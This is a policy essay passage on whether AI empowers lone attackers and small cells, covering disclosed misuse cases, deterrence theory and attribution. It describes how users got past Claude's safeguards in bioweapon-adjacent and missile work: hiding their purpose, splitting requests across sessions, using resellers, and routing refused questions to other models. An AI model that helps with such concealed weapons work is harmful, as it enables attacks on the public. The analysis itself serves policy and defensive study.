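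2. A researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models confined the researcher to two of Anthropic's weakest, which mostly helped with data analysis, planning and writing.
3. A customer of an access reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The project, at a state-associated laboratory, concerned how the family of viruses that includes smallpox evades the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus, and the filter allowed it.
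4. A state-supported researcher used Claude to build a catalogue of venom toxins and software for designing new ones. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the same molecules can paralyse.
5. A researcher in a national programme redesigned toxins on a computer and told Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports deliberately vague.

Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and it did not say that any of them meant harm. Vaccine research and weapons research can look the same from outside. Most of the scientists in the Soviet programme didn't know their work was for weapons, so even the users in these cases may not know what their results are for.

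The five had training, institutional backing and, in several cases, state funding, so none of them looks like Amodei's "disturbed loner". They had already got past most of the barriers, and Claude saved them time on the rest.

But the cases can't show whether loners are trying. Anthropic chose which cases to publish, and one of its searches covered only 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states, so it would find state scientists rather than loners. That search found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A loner who ran an open-weight model at home would not appear in Anthropic's records at all.

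The cases suggest that AI first adds to the power of people who are already capable. Some of them work for governments. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites the American intelligence agencies' 2026 assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. But a trained scientist can also act alone, as the FBI believes Bruce Ivins did in 2001, and Righetti thought that laboratory biologists were the group most likely to try. The most dangerous individual in the next few years may therefore be an embittered scientist whom AI helps outside their own speciality, rather than a complete beginner, who still has much more to learn.

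Such a person would have little trouble getting access. The relay in the third case served more than a dozen unrelated customers, and its operator seems to have had little interest in what they were doing. After Anthropic banned the platform in the first case, its operator was back within days. The platform began using software that Claude had largely written to send other companies' models the questions that Claude would refuse.

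### The missile cell and the drone team

For missiles and drones, AI can do more of the work itself, because much of what makes them accurate is software. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. The cell was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic design. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once. One wrote the code for steering and stabilising the weapon, another did research, and a third checked the first one's work.

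Claude's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but the cell got others through by hiding its purpose and dividing the work among separate sessions. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours the members asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever had a working weapon. The company banned the accounts, but by then the cell had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

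The cell's independence is doubtful. Anthropic does not name an employer, but the Houthi movement, which governs most of northern Yemen, was firing long-range missiles with Iranian help years before these models existed. The cell already had missile hardware and knew how to work with it. It used Claude in place of programmers, but still had to provide the workshop, fuel and launch site itself. The failed test would be expected if software was only one of several problems, although a single failure is normal even in state missile programmes.

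The second team comes closer to a superempowered cell. Its members were Russian, and Anthropic judged them to be a small group of freelancers, not a state body. From mid-May 2026 they used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones that would share information and choose their own targets. The target categories included "person", and the design allowed a drone to detonate without a human decision. The team trained its recognition software on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. Anthropic's account covers tests in simulation and on electronic hardware, but no flight of an armed swarm.

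These freelancers had links to a regional university. They claimed funding from the Russian defence ministry and two other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. A few years earlier, designing an autonomous swarm would have been a project for a defence company. This team did it alongside other jobs, although nobody knows whether the swarm would have worked.

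The other four cases of weapons work in Anthropic's report, three in China and one in Russia, mostly involved people connected to defence industries or research institutes. As in biology, the users were generally experts who wanted to work faster.

### Precise killing

The weapons cases support a different view from Joy's, that AI may do more to help small groups kill particular people than to help them kill large numbers. Software that can steer a weapon costs almost nothing to copy. A kilogram of explosive does no more damage than it did before AI, but a guided weapon can deliver it to a chosen person.

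Accuracy reduces the number of weapons an attacker needs. In 2006, Hezbollah fired more than 4,000 projectiles, which killed about 55 people in Israel, or roughly one for every 70 fired. Firing thousands of rockets takes an organisation the size of Hezbollah. A group that wants to kill one minister may need only one drone, if the drone can find him. In August 2018, attackers flew two explosive drones towards Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, as he spoke at a military parade in Caracas. They missed him and injured several soldiers. Better software would make such misses less likely.

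Precise weapons can cause mass killing if enough of them are used. If each drone killed two people, 500 drones would kill a thousand. But someone would have to build, store and arm the drones and move them within range, all without being noticed. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and struck several air bases. The drones were cheap, but Ukraine says the operation took the service a year and a half to prepare. AI helps least with production and secrecy, so for now states can field large swarms much more easily than small cells can.

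A targeted killing can also cause mass harm indirectly. Gavrilo Princip, whose assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand set off the First World War, got his chance by luck. An assassin with a self-guided drone would need less luck. An individual could be superempowered in this way without a new weapon of mass destruction, if the political situation were tense enough and the victim important enough.

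### The sceptics' case

Many people who study terrorism think that such possibilities get too much attention. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gives a detailed version of their argument. It begins with the risks terrorist groups take when they try a new weapon. A new kind of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce money and embarrasses the group, and repeated tests give the police more chances to find it. Guns and a few types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the last decade because they work well enough to kill and frighten people.

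When terrorists adopt technology, they usually use what others have already made cheap and reliable. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a Swiss pocket device sold to remind drivers about their parking meters. The September 11 hijackers combined two established methods, hijacking and suicide attack. In 2023 the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba used a drone to drop one of its members into Punjab. Al-Qaeda spent years trying to develop chemical and biological weapons but was never seriously capable of using them.

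The record of how terrorists use AI so far fits this pattern:

- **Propaganda.** Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan has made fake news bulletins with computer-generated presenters and has reportedly trained its media staff in AI since 2023. A group linked to al-Qaeda has offered workshops on using AI for propaganda images.
- **Money.** AI makes it easier to produce fake charities, forged documents and online scams, all of which criminals were already using.
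- **Encouragement.** Before Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, he had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend.
- **Attack planning.** Indian investigators reportedly say that the main suspect in a bombing in Delhi in November 2025 consulted YouTube and ChatGPT about making a rocket-type bomb.

In all of these, AI did an existing job more cheaply or quickly. CSIS therefore expects its effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Translation and text generation let small groups reach more people, but most people who see extremist propaganda reject it, and AI produces just as much competing material. Chatbots may help radicalise isolated people, but most isolated people never become violent.

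Untrained people often fail at violent attacks because of stress, inexperience or poor preparation, and AI cannot give them steady nerves or trustworthy colleagues. CSIS expects AI to make lower-level attackers modestly more competent, but does not expect a great increase in sophisticated attacks. It adds that terrorists have rarely shown much interest in using biological weapons to cause mass casualties, and that those who do would still need considerable expertise, money and support.

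Worrying about the wrong threat also does harm, because police and intelligence services have limited staff. An officer who spends the year on an AI-designed plague is not watching the man who has just bought a rifle, and the rifle is far more likely to kill someone.

### Why past behaviour is a weak guide

The sceptics describe most terrorists well, but the argument about superempowered individuals concerns exceptions, and a statistic about the methods used in 80% of attacks is weak evidence about them. Aum was not conservative, and kept trying new weapons through years of failure. Lone attackers may also be less cautious than groups, since they have no organisation to protect and no followers to disappoint.

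Moderate improvements can add up to a large effect. In the earlier example, moderate help with three of the six barriers increased the number of people who got through almost sixfold. And if terrorists wait to adopt a technology until it is cheap, reliable and widespread, the danger is delayed but not removed. CSIS notes that in May 2026 one website offered more than 368,000 text-generating models for anyone to download, and that the newest were probably not far behind those of the large companies.

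Past evidence is least useful for judging tools that did not exist when it was gathered. An assessment of AI-assisted hacking based on the attacks of February 2026 would have been out of date by that autumn. CSIS itself recommends regular reassessment for this reason.

Still, biology and missiles have barriers that hacking lacks, and the Yemeni cell ran into them. The reply to the sceptics also has a weakness, because the absence of attacks could never disprove it. A worried person can always say that the next model will be different. Better evidence has to come from experiments. A fair test would repeat Hong and colleagues' trial with current models, more participants and some people with university training. If the AI group still finished no more often than the internet group, the sceptics' case would be much stronger. If a third of the AI group finished, there would be little reason to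 treat hands-on skill as a reliable barrier. Reflection says in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

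## Whether individuals and small groups can be deterred

Someone able to carry out an attack may hold back for fear of the consequences. That fear is the usual explanation for why no nuclear-armed state has used its bombs on another. According to the argument about superempowered individuals, such threats would not work on a person or a small cell. President George W. Bush's government took the same view of terrorists after September 11, dismissing deterrence as useless against them in its 2002 national security strategy. Whether that view is right depends on what makes a threat work.

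### What a threat needs

Deterrence by punishment has four conditions:

1. The attacker values something they could lose.
2. The defender can find that thing and harm it.
3. The attacker believes that the defender will do so after an attack, and only after an attack.
4. Holding back leaves the attacker better off than attacking and taking the punishment.

A threat can deter only if it includes an offer to leave the other side alone if it doesn't attack. If a government means to kill a militant whatever he does, its threats give him no reason to stop.

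| Actor | Something to lose | Can the defender reach it? | Does the attacker believe the threat? | Is holding back better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Territory, armed forces, the leaders' own power | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Organised group with territory | Land, fighters, income, its cause | Mostly | Often, if the defender has followed through before | Often, because the group keeps what it has |
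| Small cell | Freedom, lives, families, a cause | Only after finding the members | Less often, since a cell expects to stay hidden | Depends on what the members want |
| Lone person who expects to die | Perhaps a reputation, a family or a cause | Very little that a lawful government would harm | It makes little difference | Rarely, once the person has decided |

The bottom row describes only some lone attackers. Theodore Kaczynski worked alone but went to great trouble to avoid capture, so he clearly valued his freedom. The threat of punishment did not deter him because the FBI could not find him for 17 years. Better detection might have deterred someone like him, but it would do much less to deter someone who plans to die in the attack.

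States don't always meet the conditions for deterrence either. A dictator who expects rebels to kill him next week may still have an army, but he has about as little to lose as a suicide bomber.

### Why threats can work on terrorist groups

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) answers three common arguments that terrorists can't be deterred: that they are irrational, that they are too committed to fear punishment, and that they have no "return address" to retaliate against. In response to the first, it points out that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose tactics that serve them. Deterrence only requires a group to give some weight to what it could lose, not to be perfectly rational.

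Supporters of deterrence answer the objection about commitment by pointing out that a large attack also needs leaders, financiers, suppliers and preachers, who don't all want martyrdom. A financier with a business and a house has a good deal to lose, and investigators can often trace the money after a big attack. Such people are easier to deter than a suicide bomber in his last minute, which is the case some critics have in mind.

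The threat of punishment is more likely to deter a plotter early on, when he thinks the attack has less chance of working. Suppose he values a successful attack at 100 and counts punishment as a loss of 60. If he gives the plot a 10% chance of success at the start, it is worth 10 to him, and a 17% chance of punishment (10 ÷ 60) is enough to deter him. On the last day, with success 80% likely, the plot is worth 80 and even certain punishment won't stop him. Trager and Zagorcheva therefore recommend punishing early steps such as fundraising and recruitment, even though these are harder to detect.

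The same calculation shows how AI could weaken deterrence without making anyone more violent. If a model persuaded the plotter, rightly or wrongly, that his early chance of success was 30% instead of 10%, the chance of punishment would have to rise from 17% to 50% to have the same effect.

Trager and Zagorcheva suggest deterring people who value their cause above their lives by threatening the cause. This can work if the government and the group both prefer some outcome to all-out conflict. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) wanted self-rule for Muslims in the southern Philippines, which mattered a great deal to the MILF and very little to the United States. After September 11, American officials threatened to put the MILF on their list of terrorist organisations, and later to withhold $30 million in aid from its region. In November 2002 the MILF promised to help arrest about 100 suspected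 members of al-Qaeda and its Southeast Asian ally Jemaah Islamiah, and it later gave the Philippine army intelligence on other militants.

Peace talks had begun before 2001, and Trager and Zagorcheva admit they can only speculate about how far the threats advanced the talks. Still, the MILF signed a peace agreement in 2014, and its leaders went on to run an autonomous regional government.

Trager and Zagorcheva's other main case, the 1996 agreement between Israel and Hezbollah, has aged less well. An Israeli bombing campaign that year drove 400,000 Lebanese from their homes but failed to stop Hezbollah's rockets. In the agreement that ended the campaign, Hezbollah promised not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel promised not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva judged that the agreement had generally held. Their article appeared in the winter of 2005–06, and the following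 July a Hezbollah raid into Israel set off a month of war.

A decade of partial restraint is worth having when the weapon is an unguided rocket, but it would be much less reassuring if the weapon could kill a million people.

Governments can retaliate even against groups with no known address. They find members of hidden groups when they spend enough on looking, and they can harm a group's cause without finding anybody, for example by arming its opponents.

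Trager and Zagorcheva think a government cannot deter a highly committed group whose aims are the exact opposite of the government's, because no outcome suits both. From an American point of view, they put only parts of al-Qaeda in this category. Such a group may also go quiet while it prepares something bigger, and officials may mistake the quiet for successful deterrence.

The argument is also about groups, and much of it does not apply to a person acting alone. A lone attacker has no financier whom the police could deter. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that a government facing several groups could promise to concentrate on whichever proves most dangerous, so that each has a reason to be less violent than the others. This requires groups that the government knows about and that expect to still exist in a year. It gives an unknown person planning a single attack no reason to hold back.

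### What holds back a person with no followers

Groups also face pressure from their own supporters. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) write that close ties to a local population restrain terrorist groups, because they could lose recruits, money and legitimacy if they killed indiscriminately. They take this point from a 2009 study by the political scientist James Piazza. It is consistent with the case of the MILF, which had a population to look after and eventually govern.

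Ties to a population only weakly restrain a group's violence. Islamic State ruled millions of people and still massacred civilians, though mostly those it regarded as enemies or outsiders. The restraint may also disappear when a group cuts itself off from society, as Aum Shinrikyo did.

The threat of losing recruits can't deter a person who has no followers, but that person may still care about family, conscience, staying alive or being admired. The wish for admirers can give a government something to bargain with. Kaczynski wanted readers, and he sent no more bombs after the Washington Post printed his essay in return for his promise to stop. But the FBI arrested him about six months later and found another finished bomb in his cabin, so nobody knows how long he would have kept his promise.

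Governments have almost no way to deter someone who wants only to kill a large number of people, because that person cares about nothing else that a government could threaten or offer. Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" consists of such people. Others who act alone may be deterrable. Many lone attackers want to be famous, to punish a particular enemy or to advance a cause, and a weapon that kills indiscriminately may serve those aims badly.

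### Deterring hosts and sponsors

If the attacker doesn't respond to threats, someone who helps the attacker might. *Global Counterterrorism* points out that terrorist groups have to recruit, train, arm and pay people, and that they depend on outsiders for money and political support. A government can threaten the people who meet each of these needs.

Efforts to deter states from sponsoring terrorist groups have a mixed record. They failed with the Taliban, who sheltered al-Qaeda despite years of American demands. The United States then drove the Taliban from power within about three months of September 11, which presumably made other governments more cautious. Trager and Zagorcheva expect sponsors to be most careful about the largest attacks, because victims retaliate in proportion to the harm. A state that might escape retaliation for helping a group bomb a barracks could not expect to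 escape it for helping destroy a city.

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, apply this to the most frightening case, in which a hostile government secretly hands a bomb to a terrorist group. Their policy brief, International Security's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, sets out the reasoning:

1. A government that didn't fear retaliation could use the bomb itself. Handing it over makes sense only if the government expects to stay anonymous.
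2. Investigators would probably identify the group. They traced 73% of past high-casualty terrorist attacks to the perpetrators, and 97% of those that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.
3. The group would lead them to the sponsor. Most terrorist groups have only one or two, and a government would trust a nuclear weapon only to a partner it had worked with for years. Iran would not stake its survival on a group based in Pakistan.
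4. Very few governments could be responsible. In 2013, by Lieber and Press's count, Pakistan was the only sponsor of terrorism with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

A handover would therefore be about as suicidal as a direct attack. The argument is persuasive, but its most quoted number, 97%, is its weakest. It comes from conventional attacks, after which groups often claim responsibility, and it measures how often investigators named the group, not the sponsor. Lieber and Press rely on the third and fourth steps to connect the group to its sponsor.

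Their argument also covers only deliberate transfers to terrorists. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation replied in *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) that the wider danger remained. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2024 report by the US National Academies that gives three ways for terrorists to carry out a nuclear attack: a state helps them, a state's controls fail, or a state collapses. Threats work well against the first. They may help with the second by encouraging governments to guard their stockpiles better, but they cannot influence a state that has collapsed.

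### When the supplier is a downloadable model

Hardly any of this reasoning applies if the attacker uses an open-weight model instead of relying on a sponsor. The developer releases the model to everyone rather than choosing whom to arm, so investigators have no long partnership to trace. The developer doesn't know that the attacker exists and probably never wanted an attack, so retaliation would be hard to justify. Threats made after the release come too late to keep the model from anyone.

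Identifying the model on an attacker's laptop doesn't narrow the list of suspects either, because perhaps a million other people have used the same file. Someone running a model at home also has no need to hide from its developer, whereas users of a hosted model have to worry about the company that runs it. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that users in the five biological cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 had hidden which countries they were in.

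Some indirect deterrence remains. Developers have offices, bank accounts and reputations, and most of them don't want to help terrorists. They resemble Trager and Zagorcheva's financiers, the people in the chain with the most to lose. A law that made developers pay for foreseeable harm could affect what they release next, at least in countries that enforced it. It would not affect models people have already downloaded.

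An attacker who wants a physical weapon also needs other suppliers, such as companies that sell laboratory equipment, synthetic DNA or explosives. These companies can lose their licences, and their staff can go to prison. Indirect deterrence is therefore more promising for biology and missiles than for hacking, where the model, the tools and the target are all online.

### Making attacks less likely to succeed

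Deterrence by denial lowers an attacker's expected chance of success, so it can work even when the defender doesn't know who the attacker is or where to find them. It matters even to people who are willing to die, because a suicide bomber who wants to kill others may not attack if he expects to die without killing anyone. For this reason, Trager and Zagorcheva think denial can work on every type of terrorist group, including those that threats of retaliation can't deter.

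The usual objection to guarding targets as a deterrent is that attackers go elsewhere. Al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998 partly because they were easier targets than well-guarded buildings in the Middle East. Trager and Zagorcheva reply that the attackers settled for a target they valued less, and that if the best targets were unguarded, terrorism would achieve more and attract more people. They have a point, but guarding some targets can still shift the harm to people at less protected ones, and those two bombings killed 224 people.

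Denial deters only if the attacker knows about the defence and believes it works. A hidden sensor may catch a plotter but can't discourage one who doesn't know about it. Denial can work quite directly in hacking, because an AI agent that finds no way in moves on to the next network. The criminal in Amazon's report did this in early 2026.

Biological attacks are harder to guard against because a government cannot stop everyone from breathing in a pathogen. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes resilience as the basis of American policy on the risks of merging biology and AI. A report published the same month by RAND, an American policy research organisation, also counts public health preparedness as deterrence, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). If a country could detect an outbreak in days and vaccinate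 people in weeks, an attacker would have less to gain from starting one.

Preparedness is more likely to deter a government planning a war than a lone killer. A general who wants to cripple an army may abandon a biological attack if the soldiers have a vaccine. Someone who would be satisfied with a thousand deaths, or who doesn't know about the preparations, may go ahead anyway. Good preparation would still save lives in that case, even though it didn't deter the attack.

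### Arrests and leaked plans

Governments don't have to deter a person they can arrest, which gives them a large advantage over individuals that they lack over other states. A person nearly always lives under some government's law, and in many countries just preparing an attack is a crime, so police there can make an arrest before the attack happens.

A state's advantage over an individual depends on where that person lives. According to the Global Terrorism Index, cited by Kempkey and colleagues, about nine in ten terrorist attacks and 98% of deaths from terrorism happen in countries in conflict. Some of these attacks are really acts of war, but the pattern is also what we would expect if working police forces stop many plots. A hacker is harder to reach, since he can attack one country from another that refuses to extradite him.

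Plots in peaceful countries often fail for ordinary reasons. In 2015 a French far-right extremist, Grégoire Moutaux, went to Ukraine to buy weapons for 15 attacks planned around the 2016 European football championship. According to Kempkey and colleagues, he offered a Ukrainian serviceman €16,000 for rifles, rocket launchers, detonators and 125 kilograms of TNT. The serviceman reported the offer to the security service, which let the sale go ahead and arrested Moutaux at the Polish border.

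A study by Kevin Strom and colleagues, *Building on Clues* (2010), suggests that this is typical. They examined 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, some foiled and some carried out. Observations by the police or the public, including officers making traffic stops, shop assistants and neighbours, led to the discovery of more than 80% of the foiled plots. Secret intelligence also mattered.

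Lone attackers often reveal their intentions beforehand. Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 of them in the United States and Europe for *Bombing Alone* (2014). In 64% of cases, the attacker had told family or friends that he intended to do something of the kind. This figure may be too high for lone attackers in general, because the sample includes people whom the police caught before they could act, and talkative plotters are easier to catch.

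Jillian Peterson and colleagues avoided that problem in a 2021 study of 170 people who had carried out mass public shootings in the United States. About 47% had communicated an intention to do harm beforehand. But their sample has the opposite bias, because it leaves out everyone who talked and was stopped. The two studies also count different crimes, so the true share of lone attackers who communicate their intentions beforehand is uncertain, though probably large.

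Everyone in the second study went on to kill, so each case is also a failure of prevention. A friend may not believe the threat, or may not want to call the police. The police also receive many reports about people who were drunk, joking or merely angry. If 10,000 people a year say something alarming and ten of them mean it, the police have to find one real plotter in every thousand. Righetti's figures showed that lone attackers also tend to stay free for years after their first preparations, which is long enough to complete most kinds of attack.

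AI may remove some of the chances to detect a plot. Kempkey and colleagues point out that a manual can't answer questions, and that a human adviser can but might report the plot. A model can adapt its advice to the plotter without involving another person. They list several attacks in 2025 in which the attacker used AI for planning, including the Tesla Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas that January, but found little evidence that AI made the attacks more effective.

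People confide for emotional as well as practical reasons, and a chatbot can meet the emotional need too. The man who took a crossbow to Windsor Castle had discussed his plan with one. A company that hosts a chatbot can search its record of the conversation and report it, and may do so more reliably than a frightened friend would. If the chatbot runs on the plotter's own computer, no one else sees the conversation.

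A plotter using a private AI model still has to buy things, practise and live among people who may notice a change in him. This gives the police a fair number of chances to detect him if he is preparing a biological virus or a truck bomb, but very few if he is running a one-day hacking campaign from his bedroom.

### Deter states and disarm everyone else

If threats work on states and arrests work on individuals, an obvious policy is to treat them differently. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a similar policy. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the AI data company Scale AI at the time.

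"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that rival powers deter each other through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), modelled on nuclear deterrence. If one state tried to gain dominance by building an AI far more capable than people, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might hack it, corrupt the model's training or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The threat of sabotage is meant to stop any state from making the attempt. For "rogue actors", the paper proposes keeping the capability out of their hands by tracking advanced AI chips, protecting the files that contain the strongest models, and building safeguards against misuse into AI services.

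The actors that can be deterred and those that can't don't divide neatly into states and non-state actors, because the term "rogue actors" covers both terrorist groups and "small pariah states". North Korea is presumably one of these states, but it has a territory, a ruling family that wants to survive and nuclear weapons it has never used in war, so it meets the conditions for deterrence better than any terrorist group does.

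MAIM also deters something different from the attacks discussed so far, namely states' attempts to build a dominant AI. It does nothing directly about a state that uses an ordinary model to design a virus. To deter that, Hendrycks and colleagues would have to rely on older threats of retaliation.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM is risky even for its intended purpose. A strike on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers. Hacking and other milder forms of sabotage may also become harder, because an advanced project could use its own AI systems to find and repair weaknesses before anyone exploited them. If those methods stopped working, rivals would have only missiles left, and each would have to decide whether attacking a data centre was worth risking a nuclear crisis.

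Historically, threats have deterred states less reliably than the absence of nuclear war suggests. Kempkey and colleagues attribute the lack of a direct great-power war during the Cold War to successful, "sometimes barely successful", management of a risk that stayed high. They think this depended on leaders having hours to decide and ways to talk to each other, and that AI could shorten the time they have. The record is worse for conventional weapons. Trager and Zagorcheva quote the political scientist Edward Rhodes, who concluded from earlier studies that conventional deterrence "will regularly fail", even when the defender has made its commitment clear.

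States are also good at staying below the level that would bring retaliation. Russia's NotPetya attack in 2017, for example, led mostly to sanctions and criminal charges. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. Deterrence did not stop it from making those weapons, though it may have stopped it from using them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI-assisted attacks may be harder to trace, which would tempt governments that expect to avoid blame.

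The other half of the plan, controlling chips and protecting model files, has a different weakness. It makes sense to control chips because, like uranium, they are physical and hard to make. But although training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, running a finished one for a single user takes very few. A system that would detect a missing shipment of 10,000 chips would not detect someone renting eight. Protecting model files helps only with models that the developer hasn't published, and the hackers of 2026 used stolen accounts and resellers to get around some of the safeguards on hosted models. These measures can usefully delay rogue actors and make their work harder, but Hendrycks and colleagues need them to do more, because they don't expect threats to stop such people.

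RAND's report of August 2026, whose lead author is Steph Guerra, examined whether to deter biological attackers or deny them the means to attack. According to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), the RAND team considered only catastrophes at least about ten times as large as Covid-19 and sorted possible attackers into six types, from a poorly equipped individual or small group to a state whose AI and biology nearly match America's. Cutting off information and materials may stop the individual but would mostly fail against a state programme, which therefore has to be deterred. The team proposes nine overlapping defences because no single one would stop every type of attacker. It expects several to be weaker if the United States acts alone, and the hardest to take more than four years to build.

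RAND broadly supports deterring states and blocking individuals, but some groups fall between the two. Its analysts think that well-funded groups, like states, are hard to block, and that ideological groups are hard to deter. Both approaches could therefore fail against a well-funded, ideological group such as Aum Shinrikyo. Even so, ordinary police work might have stopped Aum, since the police had several chances to investigate it before the subway attack.

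## Whether attackers can still be identified

A government cannot arrest or retaliate against an attacker it cannot identify. Investigators have to work out which computer or laboratory the attack came from, who was using it, and whether anyone sent that person. They may trace a break-in to a rented server without learning who rented it, or identify a hacker without learning whether he works for an intelligence service.

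### Clues in a cyberattack

Investigators use five kinds of clue to identify who carried out a cyberattack. A hacker can fake or avoid most of them, so a convincing case usually combines several.

| Clue | What investigators look for | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Code or working habits that match earlier attacks | Agents can rewrite a tool in hours, so matches become rarer |
| Infrastructure | Servers, web addresses and payments that several attacks share | Little, because an attack still has to come from somewhere |
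| Targets | Who would want what the hacker took | Little for spies, but a criminal who tries a thousand websites reveals less |
| Mistakes | A reused nickname, an exposed address, errors typical of a foreign speaker | Models remove the language errors, but beginners make plenty of others |
| Human intelligence | Reports from informers, defectors and spies | A lone hacker whose agents do the work has fewer colleagues to betray him |

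Attackers still commonly make mistakes that can help identify them. One ShinyHunters affiliate collected passwords on an industrial scale but exposed a server's address and the access codes for several messaging accounts, according to Anthropic. The company also traced about 70 apparently independent news websites to one French advertising agency because they used the same hosting.

Spying can identify attackers when technical clues are inconclusive. In 2018 Dutch journalists reported that their country's intelligence service had broken into the network of the Russian group now called Midnight Blizzard and taken over a security camera in the corridor outside the group's office, so it could see who came to work. A hacker working alone in a bedroom is harder to identify this way because there is much less for an agency to watch.

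### The anthrax letters

After a biological attack, investigators compare the organism's genes with those of laboratory samples, search records of who held the organism and who bought the equipment, and do ordinary detective work. The investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters required all three methods.

The US Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) gives the official account. Two letters postmarked 18 September went to NBC News and the New York Post, and two more, postmarked 9 October, went to Senators Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. At least one other probably reached a publisher in Florida. Twenty-two people caught anthrax and five died: a photo editor, two postal workers, a hospital employee and a 94-year-old woman whose post had probably picked up spores from another letter. About 10,000 people took antibiotics as a precaution, and Washington's main sorting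 centre stayed closed for over two years.

The 2001 anthrax letters bore the date of the September 11 attacks and the words "Death to America" and "Allah is great". Investigators did not know whether the sender was a foreign government, a terrorist group or one person, so they pursued all three possibilities. They spent 600,000 hours on the case and interviewed more than 10,000 people. The postmarks narrowed the source only to 625 street mailboxes in New Jersey. Investigators swabbed 621 of them before confirming, nearly a year after the mailings, that the letters came from a box in Princeton. The human DNA they found on one envelope belonged to the FBI technician who had tested it.

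The anthrax spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had found in nature only once, in a dead Texas cow in 1981. Fifteen American laboratories and three foreign ones held the strain. Investigators narrowed the search by using transfer records, inventories and door logs to list nearly everyone who could have had access to it.

One person on that list was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. Within four months of the attacks, eight people had given the FBI his name. He had commissioned a report on how an anthrax letter might work, and he had collected an antibiotic used against anthrax two days before each mailing. In August 2002 the public learned that the FBI was interested in him. The antibiotic turned out to be at least partly for a stubborn sinus infection, and reports like the one he commissioned were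 routine in his field. In 2008 the government cleared him and agreed to a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

Genetic evidence excluded Hatfill. When scientists grew the spores on laboratory plates, a few colonies looked different from the rest because of mutations. They developed tests for four of these mutations and applied them to about a thousand samples of the Ames strain from laboratories around the world. Only eight samples had all four, and the FBI traced all eight to a single flask, RMR-1029, at the Army institute. Hatfill had never had access to the place where the institute kept the flask.

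The flask belonged to Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher. Investigators then built most of the case against him through ordinary detective work. He had worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing and could not explain why. A post office near his home had received envelopes with the same tiny printing defects as those used in the attacks. His vaccine programme had been failing, and the attacks revived it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to charge him, so no jury heard the evidence. The department concluded that he had acted alone and closed the case in February 2010.

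The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to check the laboratory work. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the spores could have come from Ivins's flask, but that the scientific evidence did not prove that they had. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture, which the FBI had not rigorously explored. The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much skill the sender needed. Preparing the spores might have taken anywhere from two or three days to several months. The committee did not examine the detective work and took no position on Ivins's guilt.

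Doubt about the flask weakens more than one part of the case, because investigators used it both to clear Hatfill and to narrow the suspects from hundreds to a few. Ivins's late nights would still be suspicious without it, but many more people could have been the sender. The case also shows that identification can be slow. A large team needed about six years to settle on a suspect, even though the attack used a rare strain that only 18 laboratories held.

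### Why skill used to point to a state

Early in the anthrax case, some experts mistook silicon in the powder for an additive that helps spores float, which would have suggested a state weapons programme. American television news also wrongly reported that the powder contained bentonite, an additive associated with Iraq. More sensitive microscopes later showed that the silicon had formed naturally inside the spores, and tests found no bentonite. Peter Jahrling, an Army scientist who had said publicly that the spores were weaponised, said in 2008 that he had made "an honest mistake".

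In hacking, skill was a more reliable sign that a state was responsible. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, used four previously unknown software flaws and detailed knowledge of Iranian nuclear equipment to destroy centrifuges. Analysts concluded that a government must have built it. That inference depended on hardly anyone else having the specialists, money and time.

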